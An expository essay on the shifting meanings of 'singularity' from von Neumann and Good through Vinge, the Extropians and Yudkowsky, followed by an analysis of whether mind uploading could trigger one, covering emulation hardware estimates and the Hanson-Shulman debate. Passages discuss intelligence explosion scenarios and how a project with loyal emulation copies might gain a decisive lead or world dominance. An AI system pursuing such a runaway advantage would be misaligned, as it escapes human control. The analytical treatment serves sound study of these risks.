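# Mind uploading, better AI algorithms and the meaning of "singularity"

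## What "singularity" meant in early writing on machine intelligence

Some writers on the future use *singularity* to mean a break in human history that they expect technology to cause. Most of them tie the break to the arrival of minds smarter than any human, but beyond that they have never agreed on what the word means. In the *threshold* sense, the singularity is the moment when a machine or an enhanced person first reaches a stated level of ability (a *capability threshold*), such as outdoing every human. In the *self-improvement* sense, it is the runaway process that begins once smart machines start making smarter ones. The *growth* sense refers to the pace of technological progress, whether people or machines produce it. In the *unpredictability* sense, the singularity is the date beyond which nobody today can make useful predictions. Much of the early disagreement came from people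 using two or three of these senses at once.

Early writers also disagreed about causes. A *candidate cause* is a technology that someone claims would be enough, directly or through a few steps, to bring about a singularity. One candidate is *mind uploading*, scanning a particular person's brain and running a working model of it on a computer. A simulation detailed enough to behave as the brain does is called *whole brain emulation*, and a running one is an *emulation*. Another candidate is *algorithmic improvement*, getting more capability from the same hardware through better methods or code. Some people have linked the two, claiming that a good enough algorithm would supply what uploading needs.

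### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word appears in this connection as early as 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, and paraphrased von Neumann as saying that it seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quotes the passage and remarks that von Neumann appears to have been thinking of normal progress without superhuman minds. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis for a point near which a function behaves about as wildly as a function can. Both men would have known the term, but one remembered sentence is too little to tell whether von Neumann meant anything that exact.

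Seven years later the statistician I. J. Good made the argument that many later writers associate with the word, though he did not use the word. Good defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. (Later writers mostly say *superintelligence*, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.) Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. The result would be an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid succession of ever more intelligent machines that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone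 would build one in the twentieth century.

A machine that beats every human at designing machines can design something better than humans could. It does not follow that the machine can design something better than itself, or that the next machine can do the same. Good's argument depends mostly on this step, but in this passage he asserts both claims without defending them. A closely related idea is *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system improves its own ability to improve itself, so that gains lead to further gains. Good's machine builds a successor, whereas a self-improving system may also rewrite its own workings. The philosopher David Chalmers later took Good's mechanism as the core sense of "singularity".

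Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to the idea of runaway machine intelligence. He wrote about the idea for a general readership in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and described how he had come to it in his story collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987). He had tried to extrapolate technology in a straightforward way and found that he could not do so past the creation of intelligences greater than our own. History at that point reaches "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) quotes this passage in *Re: What is the singularity?* and explains the metaphor. Physicists call the centre of a black hole a singularity because gravity there tends to infinity, and the known laws of physics break down at that point. On this account, Vinge's term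 refers to the breakdown of existing models and doesn't imply that anything becomes infinite.

The paper that fixed the word in many readers' minds came in March 1993, at a symposium which NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. Vinge forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He would be surprised, he added, if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed four routes:

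- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", along with their users, as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological means of improving the natural human intellect.

Only the first of these is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense. In each of the others, humans become the superhuman mind or part of it. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces *intelligence amplification*, and he thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI. He reasoned that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, so building on that ought to take less work than finding out what people are and then reproducing all of it in machines. Some of his suggested projects were modest, such as opening chess tournaments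 to teams of a human and a computer. He also pointed out that even 100 bits per second into the brain would greatly help a stroke patient who otherwise had to pick from menus. He thought the internet might bring humanity to the singularity before any other project on his list.

The four routes in Vinge's 1993 paper do not include mind uploading. In an email discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge denied that he had dismissed it. He thought uploading had the special virtue of avoiding most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible. But in its most conservative form, it gives only what he called *weak superhumanity*, a mind of human quality that runs faster. *Strong superhumanity* would need a better mind as well as a faster one. He had explained why the difference mattered to him in the 1993 paper, where he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed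 would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. A related distinction is between an intelligence explosion and a *speed explosion*, in which minds accelerate because they run on ever faster hardware, whether or not they become cleverer.

Vinge's 1993 paper uses "singularity" in three senses. He uses the threshold sense when he writes that for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He uses the self-improvement sense when he describes a future in which nothing ever wakes up, and so there is never "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". He uses the unpredictability sense when he introduces the word, calling the singularity a point where old models must be discarded and a new reality rules. Vinge expected all three to come together, so he had little reason to distinguish them. The distinction matters to a reader who accepts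 one and doubts another, since a superhuman mind could in principle arrive and then improve slowly, and people might still be able to predict a fair amount of what it did.

Vinge was clearer about what would not count as a singularity. He took seriously the possibility that the hardware of 1992 was as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the human brain. A minority at a workshop that year defended this estimate, while most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. If the minority was right, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further progress. People would have some very powerful machines and would probably regard the period as a golden age, but progress would end there, and Vinge would not call it a singularity.

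### The arguments of 1998

Much of the early argument took place on the Extropians mailing list. Extropians were enthusiasts for life extension, space development, artificial intelligence and other technologies that most people found odd, and they took their name from *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988. Part of their FAQ survives as *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues. *Selected Items* defines the singularity as the period when progress is fastest, singular because it happens once, and the definition doesn't involve a superhuman mind. It argues that a new technology such as agriculture lets the population grow, which puts more brains to work, so the next technology comes sooner. Fundamental limits like the speed of light must eventually slow this down, so there will be one period of fastest progress. Krieger and colleagues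 compare this definition with Vinge's and observe that a horizon of prediction ought to recede as people move towards it.

A growth definition invites people to work out a date, and the same document does so:

- Brain: about 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 synapses and a peak firing rate of 1,000 times a second, for a raw rate of 10¹⁷ bits per second.
- Computers: about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits per second for a 64-bit chip running at 300 MHz, and so about 2 × 10¹² for the hundred PCs that one engineer's cost would buy.

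The shortfall is a factor of 50,000. If performance for a given price doubles every two years, closing the gap takes sixteen doublings, or 32 years. Counting from 1998, that gives 2030, near the most common guess of about 2035. This calculation compares only raw signalling rates and leaves out the software, which Vinge had expected to be the tricky part.

By the summer of 1998, the word "singularity" was confusing newcomers. In *The Singularity*, Bryan Moss (1998) told the list that he kept hearing the word but was not sure he understood it, and he described the scenarios he had come across. In one, population growth goes to infinity on a graph, so something has to happen (perhaps everybody uploads). In another, AI speeds up the creation of more powerful computers and intelligences. In a third, a superintelligence emerges. Moss thought the first stretched statistics too far. He objected to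 the second because computing power was already a major factor in its own growth, and he saw no reason why the trend should suddenly change.

That September, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept of the singularity, and 13 did, as he reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Two weeks of open discussion on the Extropians list followed. Hanson complained that many people expected a big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, so no single view got enough criticism to make progress. He therefore limited the discussion to the opinions of Vinge, the person most associated with the word "singularity".

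It did not work. Damien Sullivan argued that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the singularity had already happened. No one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies design and build them, so a company is already a superhuman intelligence if judged by what it can do. Sullivan has a case if a capability threshold counts groups of people, and groups are hard to rule out because Vinge himself included networks and their users as a route to superhuman intelligence. (Vinge recalled someone in a conference audience in 1982 saying that this version of the singularity had happened centuries ago.) Vinge then reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and its existence would bring forms of progress that are qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. Neither claim involves speed. Vinge still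 thought a "very hard takeoff", meaning an extremely sudden one, was the most likely outcome, but that was a prediction about the singularity, not part of the concept. Hanson gave up, writing that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Two days later Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity debate*, posted a parody in biblical verses in which each man saw the singularity as if he himself had invented it.

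In December a member called Andrew Ducker, who had been listening in on these conversations, asked for a poll on what people thought the singularity was, what would cause it and why it was a good thing.

In a reply dated 8 December, den Otter (1998) defined the singularity as the point at which a superintelligence comes into being, whether fully artificial, an enhanced human or a hybrid, and the era of *Homo sapiens* effectively ends. Den Otter thought the most likely causes were AI research and *nanotechnology*, the hoped-for ability to build machines with atomic precision, and expected a major advance in either to lead soon to one in the other. Den Otter also saw a considerable chance that the singularity would kill most people, and advised causing it oneself, by uploading and becoming the superintelligence, because no other course gave anyone control over what followed.

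Anders Sandberg (1998) replied two days later that everybody seemed to have their own definition, which made the singularity hard to discuss, and that many current definitions smacked of millenarianism. He preferred to see it as a process in which technology, knowledge and human development feed back on themselves and grow ever stronger. In his view, this requires neither a super-AI nor improved humans, so long as humankind's collective intelligence grows very fast. Sandberg credited something like this idea to Vinge, but this is only half right, because Vinge allowed for networks of people and machines but required the result to be superhuman.

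Den Otter's singularity would have happened if a superintelligence appeared but technology kept advancing at its old pace, while Sandberg's would not. The reverse would be true if ordinary people with good tools pushed progress to an extreme rate. They disagree about causes because they define the singularity differently. Den Otter needs technologies that can produce a superintelligence, and he includes uploading because he thinks an uploaded person could become one. For Sandberg, nearly anything that helps people think together is a contributory cause, so it is hard to single out any technology as *the* cause.

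Other writers treated the causes as interchangeable. *Paths to the Singularity* lists "threshold technologies", any one of which could trigger the event. The resulting entity could then put the remaining technologies into effect at once, so to human onlookers they would all seem to arrive together. If so, it would be hard to tell afterwards which technology came first, even though the question matters a great deal beforehand. Yudkowsky, by contrast, said in a posting to the Extropians list, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, that he expected AI to bring about the singularity. He argued that surgical enhancement of human intelligence has to begin in infancy and needs years of lead time. It also improves more slowly, because enhanced people must first improve the technology before it can enhance people further.

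### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a March 2000 letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, Yudkowsky objected to a columnist who had defined the singularity by the rapid pace of change and by graphs of processing power. He conceded that people now often used the word that way, but said it was not the historical meaning. He thought the infinities had returned through a half-serious argument that he had made himself. If computing speed doubles in two years, and computer-based AIs then take over the research, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three months. Counting the first two years, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Other graphs that ran to infinity, including those of world population, then got mixed up with Vinge's idea, although they had nothing to do with intelligence.

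He returned to the subject in September 2007, in an essay from MIRI (2007), the research institute he had founded in 2000, then still called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He argued that discussion of the singularity had split into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of *accelerating change* is that human intuitions about change are linear, while each technological advance speeds up later ones. People therefore expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, which is too little. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so one can forecast fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive. Yudkowsky named the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.

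The *event horizon* school is Vinge's. Humans have been the smartest minds on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and human brains have produced all its technology. The school's core claim is that once technology improves on those brains, the future becomes different in kind and weirder than most science fiction. The strong version holds that the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, since to know where Deep Blue, the chess computer, would move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. Hal Finney had raised a difficulty for this argument in the discussions of 1998. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it treats a human as a large animal to avoid, and its expectations are accurate enough at that coarse level. People might likewise foresee some things about minds far above their own.

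The *intelligence explosion* is the view of Good and Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that makes minds smarter creates a feedback loop in which smarter minds make better technology for making minds smarter. That technology could be brain-computer interfaces or AI. The strong claim is that the loop "goes FOOM", which became the debate's slang for one system's very sudden rise from modest to overwhelming ability. Yudkowsky compared this to a chain of nuclear fissions. If each improvement triggers on average *k* further improvements of similar size, a single improvement yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in all. If *k* is 0.9, the total never passes 10 and the process fizzles out. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred improvements, and the ascent continues until physical limits stop it. This arithmetic doesn't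 determine how long a round takes. Yudkowsky's argument for suddenness relied on a separate premise, that progress would move to the timescale of transistors once human neurons were no longer doing the work.

In Yudkowsky's view, the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Somebody who extends Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like contradicts the strong event horizon, on which such predictions are impossible. They also contradict the strong intelligence explosion, on which progress after that point is much faster than the old curve. The strong event horizon and the strong intelligence explosion also conflict, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. A forecast that the first smarter-than-human minds will quickly become superintelligent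 is a forecast about a period that the strong event horizon treats as unpredictable.

He objected to definitions of the singularity that lead to no further claims. His example was the Extropians' definition, the time of fastest progress. He asked what makes such a moment interesting apart from its definition, and what follows from it, since a thesis needs premises and conclusions. This is a fair test, and the three schools pass it. His history is less reliable. He called the event horizon the original meaning and credited Vinge with coining the word, but Vinge himself had quoted von Neumann, who used it decades earlier to describe accelerating progress. Vinge also doesn't fit within one school, because his 1993 paper describes accelerating progress, the event horizon and a runaway growth in intelligence, all in its first two pages.

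### The institute drops the word

Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularized the growth sense. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the institute, described the consequences in a LessWrong post, *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”*. A potential supporter had sent the institute's summary of its mission to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "singularity", apparently stopped reading, and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves. The summary did not mention accelerating change, and an intelligence explosion does not depend on such change. A friend in Britain avoided the word when he talked about the risks of AI, because the people he knew thought the accelerating-change singularity was "a bit mental".

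Muehlhauser complained that the word used to mean an intelligence explosion, the arrival of machine superintelligence, or an event horizon, but that since the book most people took it to mean accelerating change. This is believable as a report of how outsiders heard the word in his day, but it oversimplifies the history. Krieger and colleagues, Sandberg and the columnist in *Dr. Dobb's Journal* had all used a growth sense before 2000, and von Neumann's remark was already about acceleration. The older meaning that Muehlhauser wanted back was also three meanings, as his own list shows. One reader of the post doubted that explaining the distinctions would help, because to an outsider they would sound like doctrinal squabbling among people who obsess over technology curves.

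Singularity University added to the confusion. It opened in 2008, with Kurzweil as its driving force, to teach and encourage new technology, and had little in common with the institute apart from the word "singularity". Kurzweil had also helped the institute launch its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006. According to *The Singularity Wars*, a short history on LessWrong, the university bought the Summit and the "Singularity" brand from the institute. *We are now the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI)* (Muehlhauser, 2013) announced the institute's new name on 30 January 2013. Its mission stayed the same, and it had picked a generic name partly to leave room for changes in its activities. Later that year it published the arguments between Hanson and its founder, Yudkowsky, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The opening pages introduce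 Yudkowsky as the foremost researcher on "Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement".

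## How mind uploading could bring on a singularity

The argument that mind uploading could cause a singularity is that an uploaded person would be software, which people could copy, run on faster hardware and perhaps edit. Uploading alone would not make the person cleverer. The size of the effect depends on how much computing power an emulation needs, who controls the first emulations, and how much of the world's work consists of thinking.

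### From a brain to a running model

The standard plan comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. It has three steps:

- **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. The workshop settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are 50 nanometres across or less.
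- **Interpretation.** Software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. This yields a wiring map, or *connectome*. The software also has to estimate things that a picture doesn't show directly, such as how strongly each synapse acts.
- **Simulation.** A computer stores the state of every part and recalculates it many times a second from the states of the parts connected to it. A simulated body and surroundings supply sensations and respond to movements.

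Uploading a mind does not require a theory of intelligence. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compares it to *porting*, which is moving a program to a new kind of computer. He notes that an engineer can port a program without understanding it, so long as they understand the language it is written in. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as synapses and cells. Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and thought that designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever face, so he took seriously the possibility that uploads would come first.

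Uploading a person requires a model that reproduces how the brain works internally as well as how the person acts. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a brain as a state x that changes with its inputs I according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second system *simulates* the brain if the same inputs lead to the same outputs, within some tolerance. It *emulates* the brain only if its internal rule is also the same as f, once the states of one system are translated into those of the other. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory itself, or would report that it had none.

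Whole brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call *scale separation*. You can emulate an old computer by keeping track of its bits and ignoring its electrons, because the electrons affect the computation only through the bits. Emulating a brain needs a similar cut-off somewhere between the atom and the whole brain. They concede that if the brain is more like a turbulent fluid, where small eddies keep changing the large ones, no such cut-off exists and whole brain emulation is infeasible.

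They set out eleven possible levels of detail and polled the workshop. Most attendees chose levels 4 to 6. Level 4 is a *spiking network*, which tracks when each neuron fires and the state of each synapse. Level 5 adds the electrical behaviour of small compartments within each cell, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals in those compartments. Two people thought that less detail might be enough, and two thought that the first emulations might have to include the states and positions of protein complexes. This informal poll is weak evidence about biology, but most of the hardware estimates below depend on it.

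Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that can do a human job from one that is conscious, and both of these from one that continues the original person. The argument that uploading could lead to a singularity through acceleration depends only on the ability to do the job, while a person who hopes to survive by uploading also needs the emulation to continue who they are.

### Numbers, speed and quality

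People can get more thinking out of an emulation by making more copies (numbers), running each copy faster (speed), or improving the mind itself (quality).

Mind uploading could increase the number of engineers without making any of them more intelligent. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train an engineer, but a copy of an emulated engineer can start work as soon as it is running. Copies help most with work that can be divided into parts.

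Running emulations faster also doesn't require making them more intelligent, and it helps with work that can't be divided, such as a long proof in which each step depends on the last. An emulation running at 100 times human speed does a century of thinking in a calendar year. If emulations design faster computers and move onto them, they can design the next generation in less calendar time, and so on, in a loop called the speed explosion.

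Improving the quality of an upload's thinking is harder, because a scan shows how the parts are connected but not why the arrangement works. An easier alternative is to choose whom to scan. If a project copies only its best researcher, the average ability of its staff rises even though no individual has improved. Experimenters could also use trial and error, changing something in a copy, checking whether it still thinks clearly, and restoring the saved version if it doesn't.

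In his November 2008 post *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson expected firms to experiment in this way mainly to save computing power. He thought they would easily find several orders of magnitude of savings before progress got hard. Yudkowsky objected to the ethics, since a failed experiment could amount to torture or murder. He also doubted that anyone could get such savings without understanding the brain's software well enough to write an AI from scratch. He argued that a technology that could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them mad could also upgrade them. Hanson replied that a willing volunteer could take part ethically, and that his estimate of the savings was relative to the first emulation, which would probably be far too detailed.

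Hanson's reply is sound but limited. Level 6 of the roadmap requires ten million times as much computation as level 4. Somebody who discovered that the chemical detail was unnecessary would reduce the computation by that factor and learn little about intelligence. Yudkowsky's objection applies to any further reductions people want.

### The hardware for a thousand fast copies

If one emulation running at human speed needs F operations a second, then N copies at s times human speed need

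N × s × F operations a second.

If F is 10¹⁸, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a spiking network, a thousand copies running at 100 times human speed would need 1,000 × 100 × 10¹⁸ = 10²³ operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at a little over 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 10¹⁵ per chip. The thousand copies would therefore need about 100 million chips, or a thousand such clusters.

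The answer changes enormously with the level of detail:

| Level of detail | Operations a second, one copy | Memory, one copy (terabytes) | Chips for one copy at human speed | Chips for 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 1,000 | 10⁸ |
| 5: electrical compartments | 10²² | 10,000 | 10⁷ | 10¹² |
| 6: chemical concentrations | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ |

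The figures for operations and memory are Sandberg and Bostrom's, and the numbers of chips are calculated from them. The figure of 10¹⁸ operations a second is the low end of the range that most of the workshop found plausible, and it may be too low even for its own level of emulation. The roadmap lists 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations for each connection and 1,000 time steps a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), also puts a human-scale simulation at about 10¹⁹, which would raise the number of chips needed for the thousand copies to a billion. AI Impacts (2015) collected other estimates that run from 10¹² to 10²⁸, but these are for the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities by any method.

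The same hardware can run more copies at a lower speed or fewer at a higher speed. The machine that runs 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed could instead run 100,000 copies at human speed. But the formula covers only arithmetic, not memory. The web edition puts the memory for one human-scale simulation at 1 to 3 petabytes, while a large chip of 2025 holds 288 gigabytes. Storing one emulation would therefore take about 3,500 to 10,500 such chips, several times the number needed for the arithmetic at level 4.

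High speed also leaves the chips less time to exchange messages. If a simulation takes 1,000 steps a second at human speed, each step lasts a millisecond. At a million times human speed, each step lasts a nanosecond. Light travels 30 centimetres in that time, so any signal needed for the next step has to come from a chip closer than that. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power.

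### Hanson's economy of emulations

Hanson's case for very fast growth rests mostly on copying. In his 1994 article he imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. A lender offers to pay for the hardware to run a copy of her. The copy would earn a lawyer's fees, repay the loan and live on the rest, and the lawyer agrees as long as she thinks such a life would be worth living. The same offer then makes sense for more copies. Each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so fees fall until they approach the lowest wage that at least one uploaded lawyer will accept. A handful of willing people is enough, and many of the world's contract lawyers might end up as copies of one person.

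The economy grows faster because labour stops being scarce. Today a country can build factories much more quickly than it can raise workers. In Hanson's scenario, the population can grow as fast as factories can make computers and bodies, provided somebody pays for them and the economy can absorb the new workers. Wages fall for ordinary humans as well as uploads, while total wealth rises. People who own shares or land do well, but those who have only their labour to sell do badly unless they acquire other assets in time or the state taxes uploads on their behalf.

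*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's forecast of how fast such an economy might grow. He expects a transition, sometime in the next few centuries and lasting about a decade, after which the world economy may double every few months or faster. The present doubling time he uses is fifteen years, or growth of about 4.7 per cent a year. The description of a talk by Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, raises the possibility of a doubling every month, which would amount to about 4,000-fold growth in a year. These figures come largely from past trends. Hanson sees a series of jumps to faster growth, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and expects the next jump to resemble them. That is a short series to predict from, and the mechanism of copying doesn't by itself imply a doubling time of a month rather than, say, two years.

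Hanson doesn't expect one group to end up in charge. In *Emulations Go Foom* he assumes that many teams compete and that information leaks between them. Different teams may be the first to build a faithful emulation, to sell one and to make them cheap. Making them cheap requires thousands of small improvements and good relations with suppliers and regulators. The leader might earn trillions, and a leading nation might even dominate the world as Britain did after starting the Industrial Revolution. But Hanson finds it hard to see how anyone could get far enough ahead to take over the world without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

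### Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman, at one time a visiting fellow at MIRI, thought that the first project with cheap emulations would have good reason to use them itself instead of selling them. Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, starts from the moment when running an emulated brain engineer costs less than hiring a human one. Until then, a few thousand humans have been making steady progress. Now the project can run as many engineers as its hardware allows, and their job is to make emulations cheaper. He writes this as a small model with three quantities:

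- s, the researcher-years that people and emulations have put into improving emulation design;
- h, the project's hardware, which stays fixed in the short run;
- e, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which depends on s.

Research accumulates at the rate ds/dt = h × e(s). If e is proportional to s, so that e = a × s for some constant a, the stock of research doubles every 0.69/(a × h) years. Ten times the hardware cuts the doubling time to a tenth. Each doubling takes longer than the last if e rises more slowly than s, and less time if e rises faster.

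Shulman concludes that too little hardware makes self-improvement very slow, while ten times more than steady growth requires produces an immediate explosion. The equation supports only the weaker claim that a project with ten times the hardware goes through exactly the same history ten times as fast. Whether its growth speeds up or peters out depends on e(s), and nobody knows what that function is for emulations. Extra hardware could still decide who wins, because rivals and governments act on calendar time.

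The model also treats ten million researchers working for a day as equal to about 27,000 researchers working for a year. Real research doesn't divide up this easily, although running fewer copies at higher speed would reduce the problem. Running ten million copies at human speed would take ten billion present-day chips, even at the low figure of 10¹⁸. Shulman starts with an emulation that costs less than a good salary, which assumes that either hardware or emulations have already become vastly cheaper.

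Hanson replied that having wealth doesn't give anyone a special advantage in finding ways to get more. He also invoked *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative that somebody gives up. A project that uses an emulation for its own research loses the rent a customer would have paid, so its own emulations aren't really cheap. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow the money it needed. Shulman answered that this works only if lenders trust the courts to enforce repayment and governments leave the firm alone. He also said that at first nobody else would know how to make a cost-effective emulation.

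Opportunity cost is a strong argument once a market in emulations exists. Before that, outsiders can't get an emulated researcher at any price, and the dispute is about how long the leader waits before selling and how long rivals take to catch up. Hanson thought the leader would find the revenue irresistible. Shulman thought a patient owner would hold back, because the technology becomes more valuable as it improves and selling would end the monopoly. If the lead lasts six months and the emulations run at 100 times human speed, the leader gets fifty years of thinking that nobody else has. Miller, however, imagined a first emulation that needs ten seconds to think what a human thinks in one. At that speed, a six-month lead would give the leader 18 days of thinking. Shulman's scenario therefore requires hardware to be plentiful by the time emulation first succeeds.

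They disagreed just as much about coordination. Shulman proposed that a project could scan people who share its aims, test copies for loyalty, and regularly replace them with saved versions so that their values don't drift. This would produce a workforce of millions, more cohesive than any cartel in history. Hanson thought that firms would choose people for their sanity and earning power, not for pathological loyalty, and that copies would quarrel as twins and ideologues do. Shulman later argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition itself would favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Hanson had already allowed in 1994 that some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly. Nobody has copied a person, so there is no evidence on which kind would prevail.

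However, Shulman's scenario doesn't depend on a firm keeping its secret, because he expected any American or Chinese president who understood the technology to nationalize it. The state could then supply both the secrecy and the hardware. Hanson answered that nuclear weapons are only good for war, whereas countries would adopt emulation as they adopt other technologies that cut costs. I find it hard to believe that governments would treat a replacement for most human labour as an ordinary cost saving, but taking control of a project doesn't by itself give a government a lasting lead over others.

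### Experiments and factories do not speed up

A mind that runs 100 times faster still has to wait for cells to grow and concrete to set. If thinking takes 90 per cent of the time on a project and waiting for the physical world takes the rest, then at 100 times the thinking speed the project takes 0.9/100 + 0.1 = 0.109 of the original time, so it goes about nine times as fast. No increase in thinking speed can make the project more than ten times as fast, because the waiting still takes a tenth of the original time.

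The same problem limits the speed explosion. Suppose each new generation of chips doubles speed, and the first takes eighteen months to design and six to build. If emulations do the designing and move onto each new generation, the successive generations take 2 years, then 1.25, then 0.88, then 0.69. These times approach the six months that building takes, so speed ends up doubling about every six months instead of every two years. But it never becomes infinite in a finite time, as it did in Yudkowsky's half-serious argument.

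Hanson recognized the difficulty in 1994. Early uploads would work alongside ordinary humans and manage processes tuned to human speeds, so running much faster might not be worth the cost of the hardware. He expected this to change as uploads became a larger part of the economy, because whole communities could then standardize on a faster speed. Their bodies could keep up if they were small enough. On his assumptions about future nanotechnology, a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall could move about 260 times faster than ours and hold a brain that ran equally fast. It would use about 16 watts, so it would glow in air and might have to live underwater to keep cool. If anyone can build such bodies, uploads could handle objects at their own speed, but they would still have to wait for processes they can't speed up, such as a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

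Shulman answered that emulations could do work that needs little from the physical world, such as writing books, music and software, selling them online and spending the proceeds on computing time. They could also improve emulation software, where the experimental subject is itself a program and speeds up along with the experimenter. A thousand copies could run a thousand experiments at once, if they had the laboratories. But the speed explosion itself needs new chips, which have to come from factories. Shulman suggested that automated nanotechnology might let factories double in under a week, but this answer depends on a second unproven technology.

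### Where brain emulation stands

No one has emulated a human brain, mainly because researchers lack the data to put into the model. Hardware is no longer the main obstacle, since the cluster of 100,000 chips could in theory supply the arithmetic for a hundred human brains at level 4. Progress has been greatest in small animals.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its first wiring map in 1986 and now have around ten complete maps, but after forty years researchers still can't fully emulate the worm. Models that combine its nervous system with a simulated body and surroundings reproduce basic behaviours, but the best recordings of a living worm cover only about half its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that highly predictive models trained purely on recordings would need almost ten times more data than exists.

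The adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Researchers have mapped the wiring of a female's brain and a male's entire central nervous system, and have fully checked both maps. Whole-brain models built on the fly's wiring correctly predict how certain neurons respond and what particular circuits do in feeding and grooming, but they do not reproduce the fly's full behaviour. Like most brain models, they largely leave out *neuromodulation*, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond, for example when an animal is hungry. The maps show little of each synapse's molecular make-up, so modellers have to infer much of what the synapse does.

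Claims to have emulated an insect need care because "emulated" can mean rather little. In the web edition, Zanichelli and colleagues define a *minimal brain emulation* as a model that covers nearly all of an animal's neurons, follows an accurate wiring map, includes different cell types and runs at the timescale on which neurons fire. Each neuron can be modeled as a single point. A fly model could meet these conditions without being able to learn, and according to the full survey, meeting the minimum doesn't make an emulation faithful.

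In larval zebrafish, which have about 100,000 neurons, researchers can record activity across roughly 80 per cent of the brain, though usually too slowly to catch individual firings. Their models reproduce how the fish controls its eye position and swims along with a moving scene. A benchmark called ZAPBench tests how well models can use ten seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons to predict the next thirty. This checks whether a model gets the animal's inner workings right, which can't be established just by matching its behaviour.

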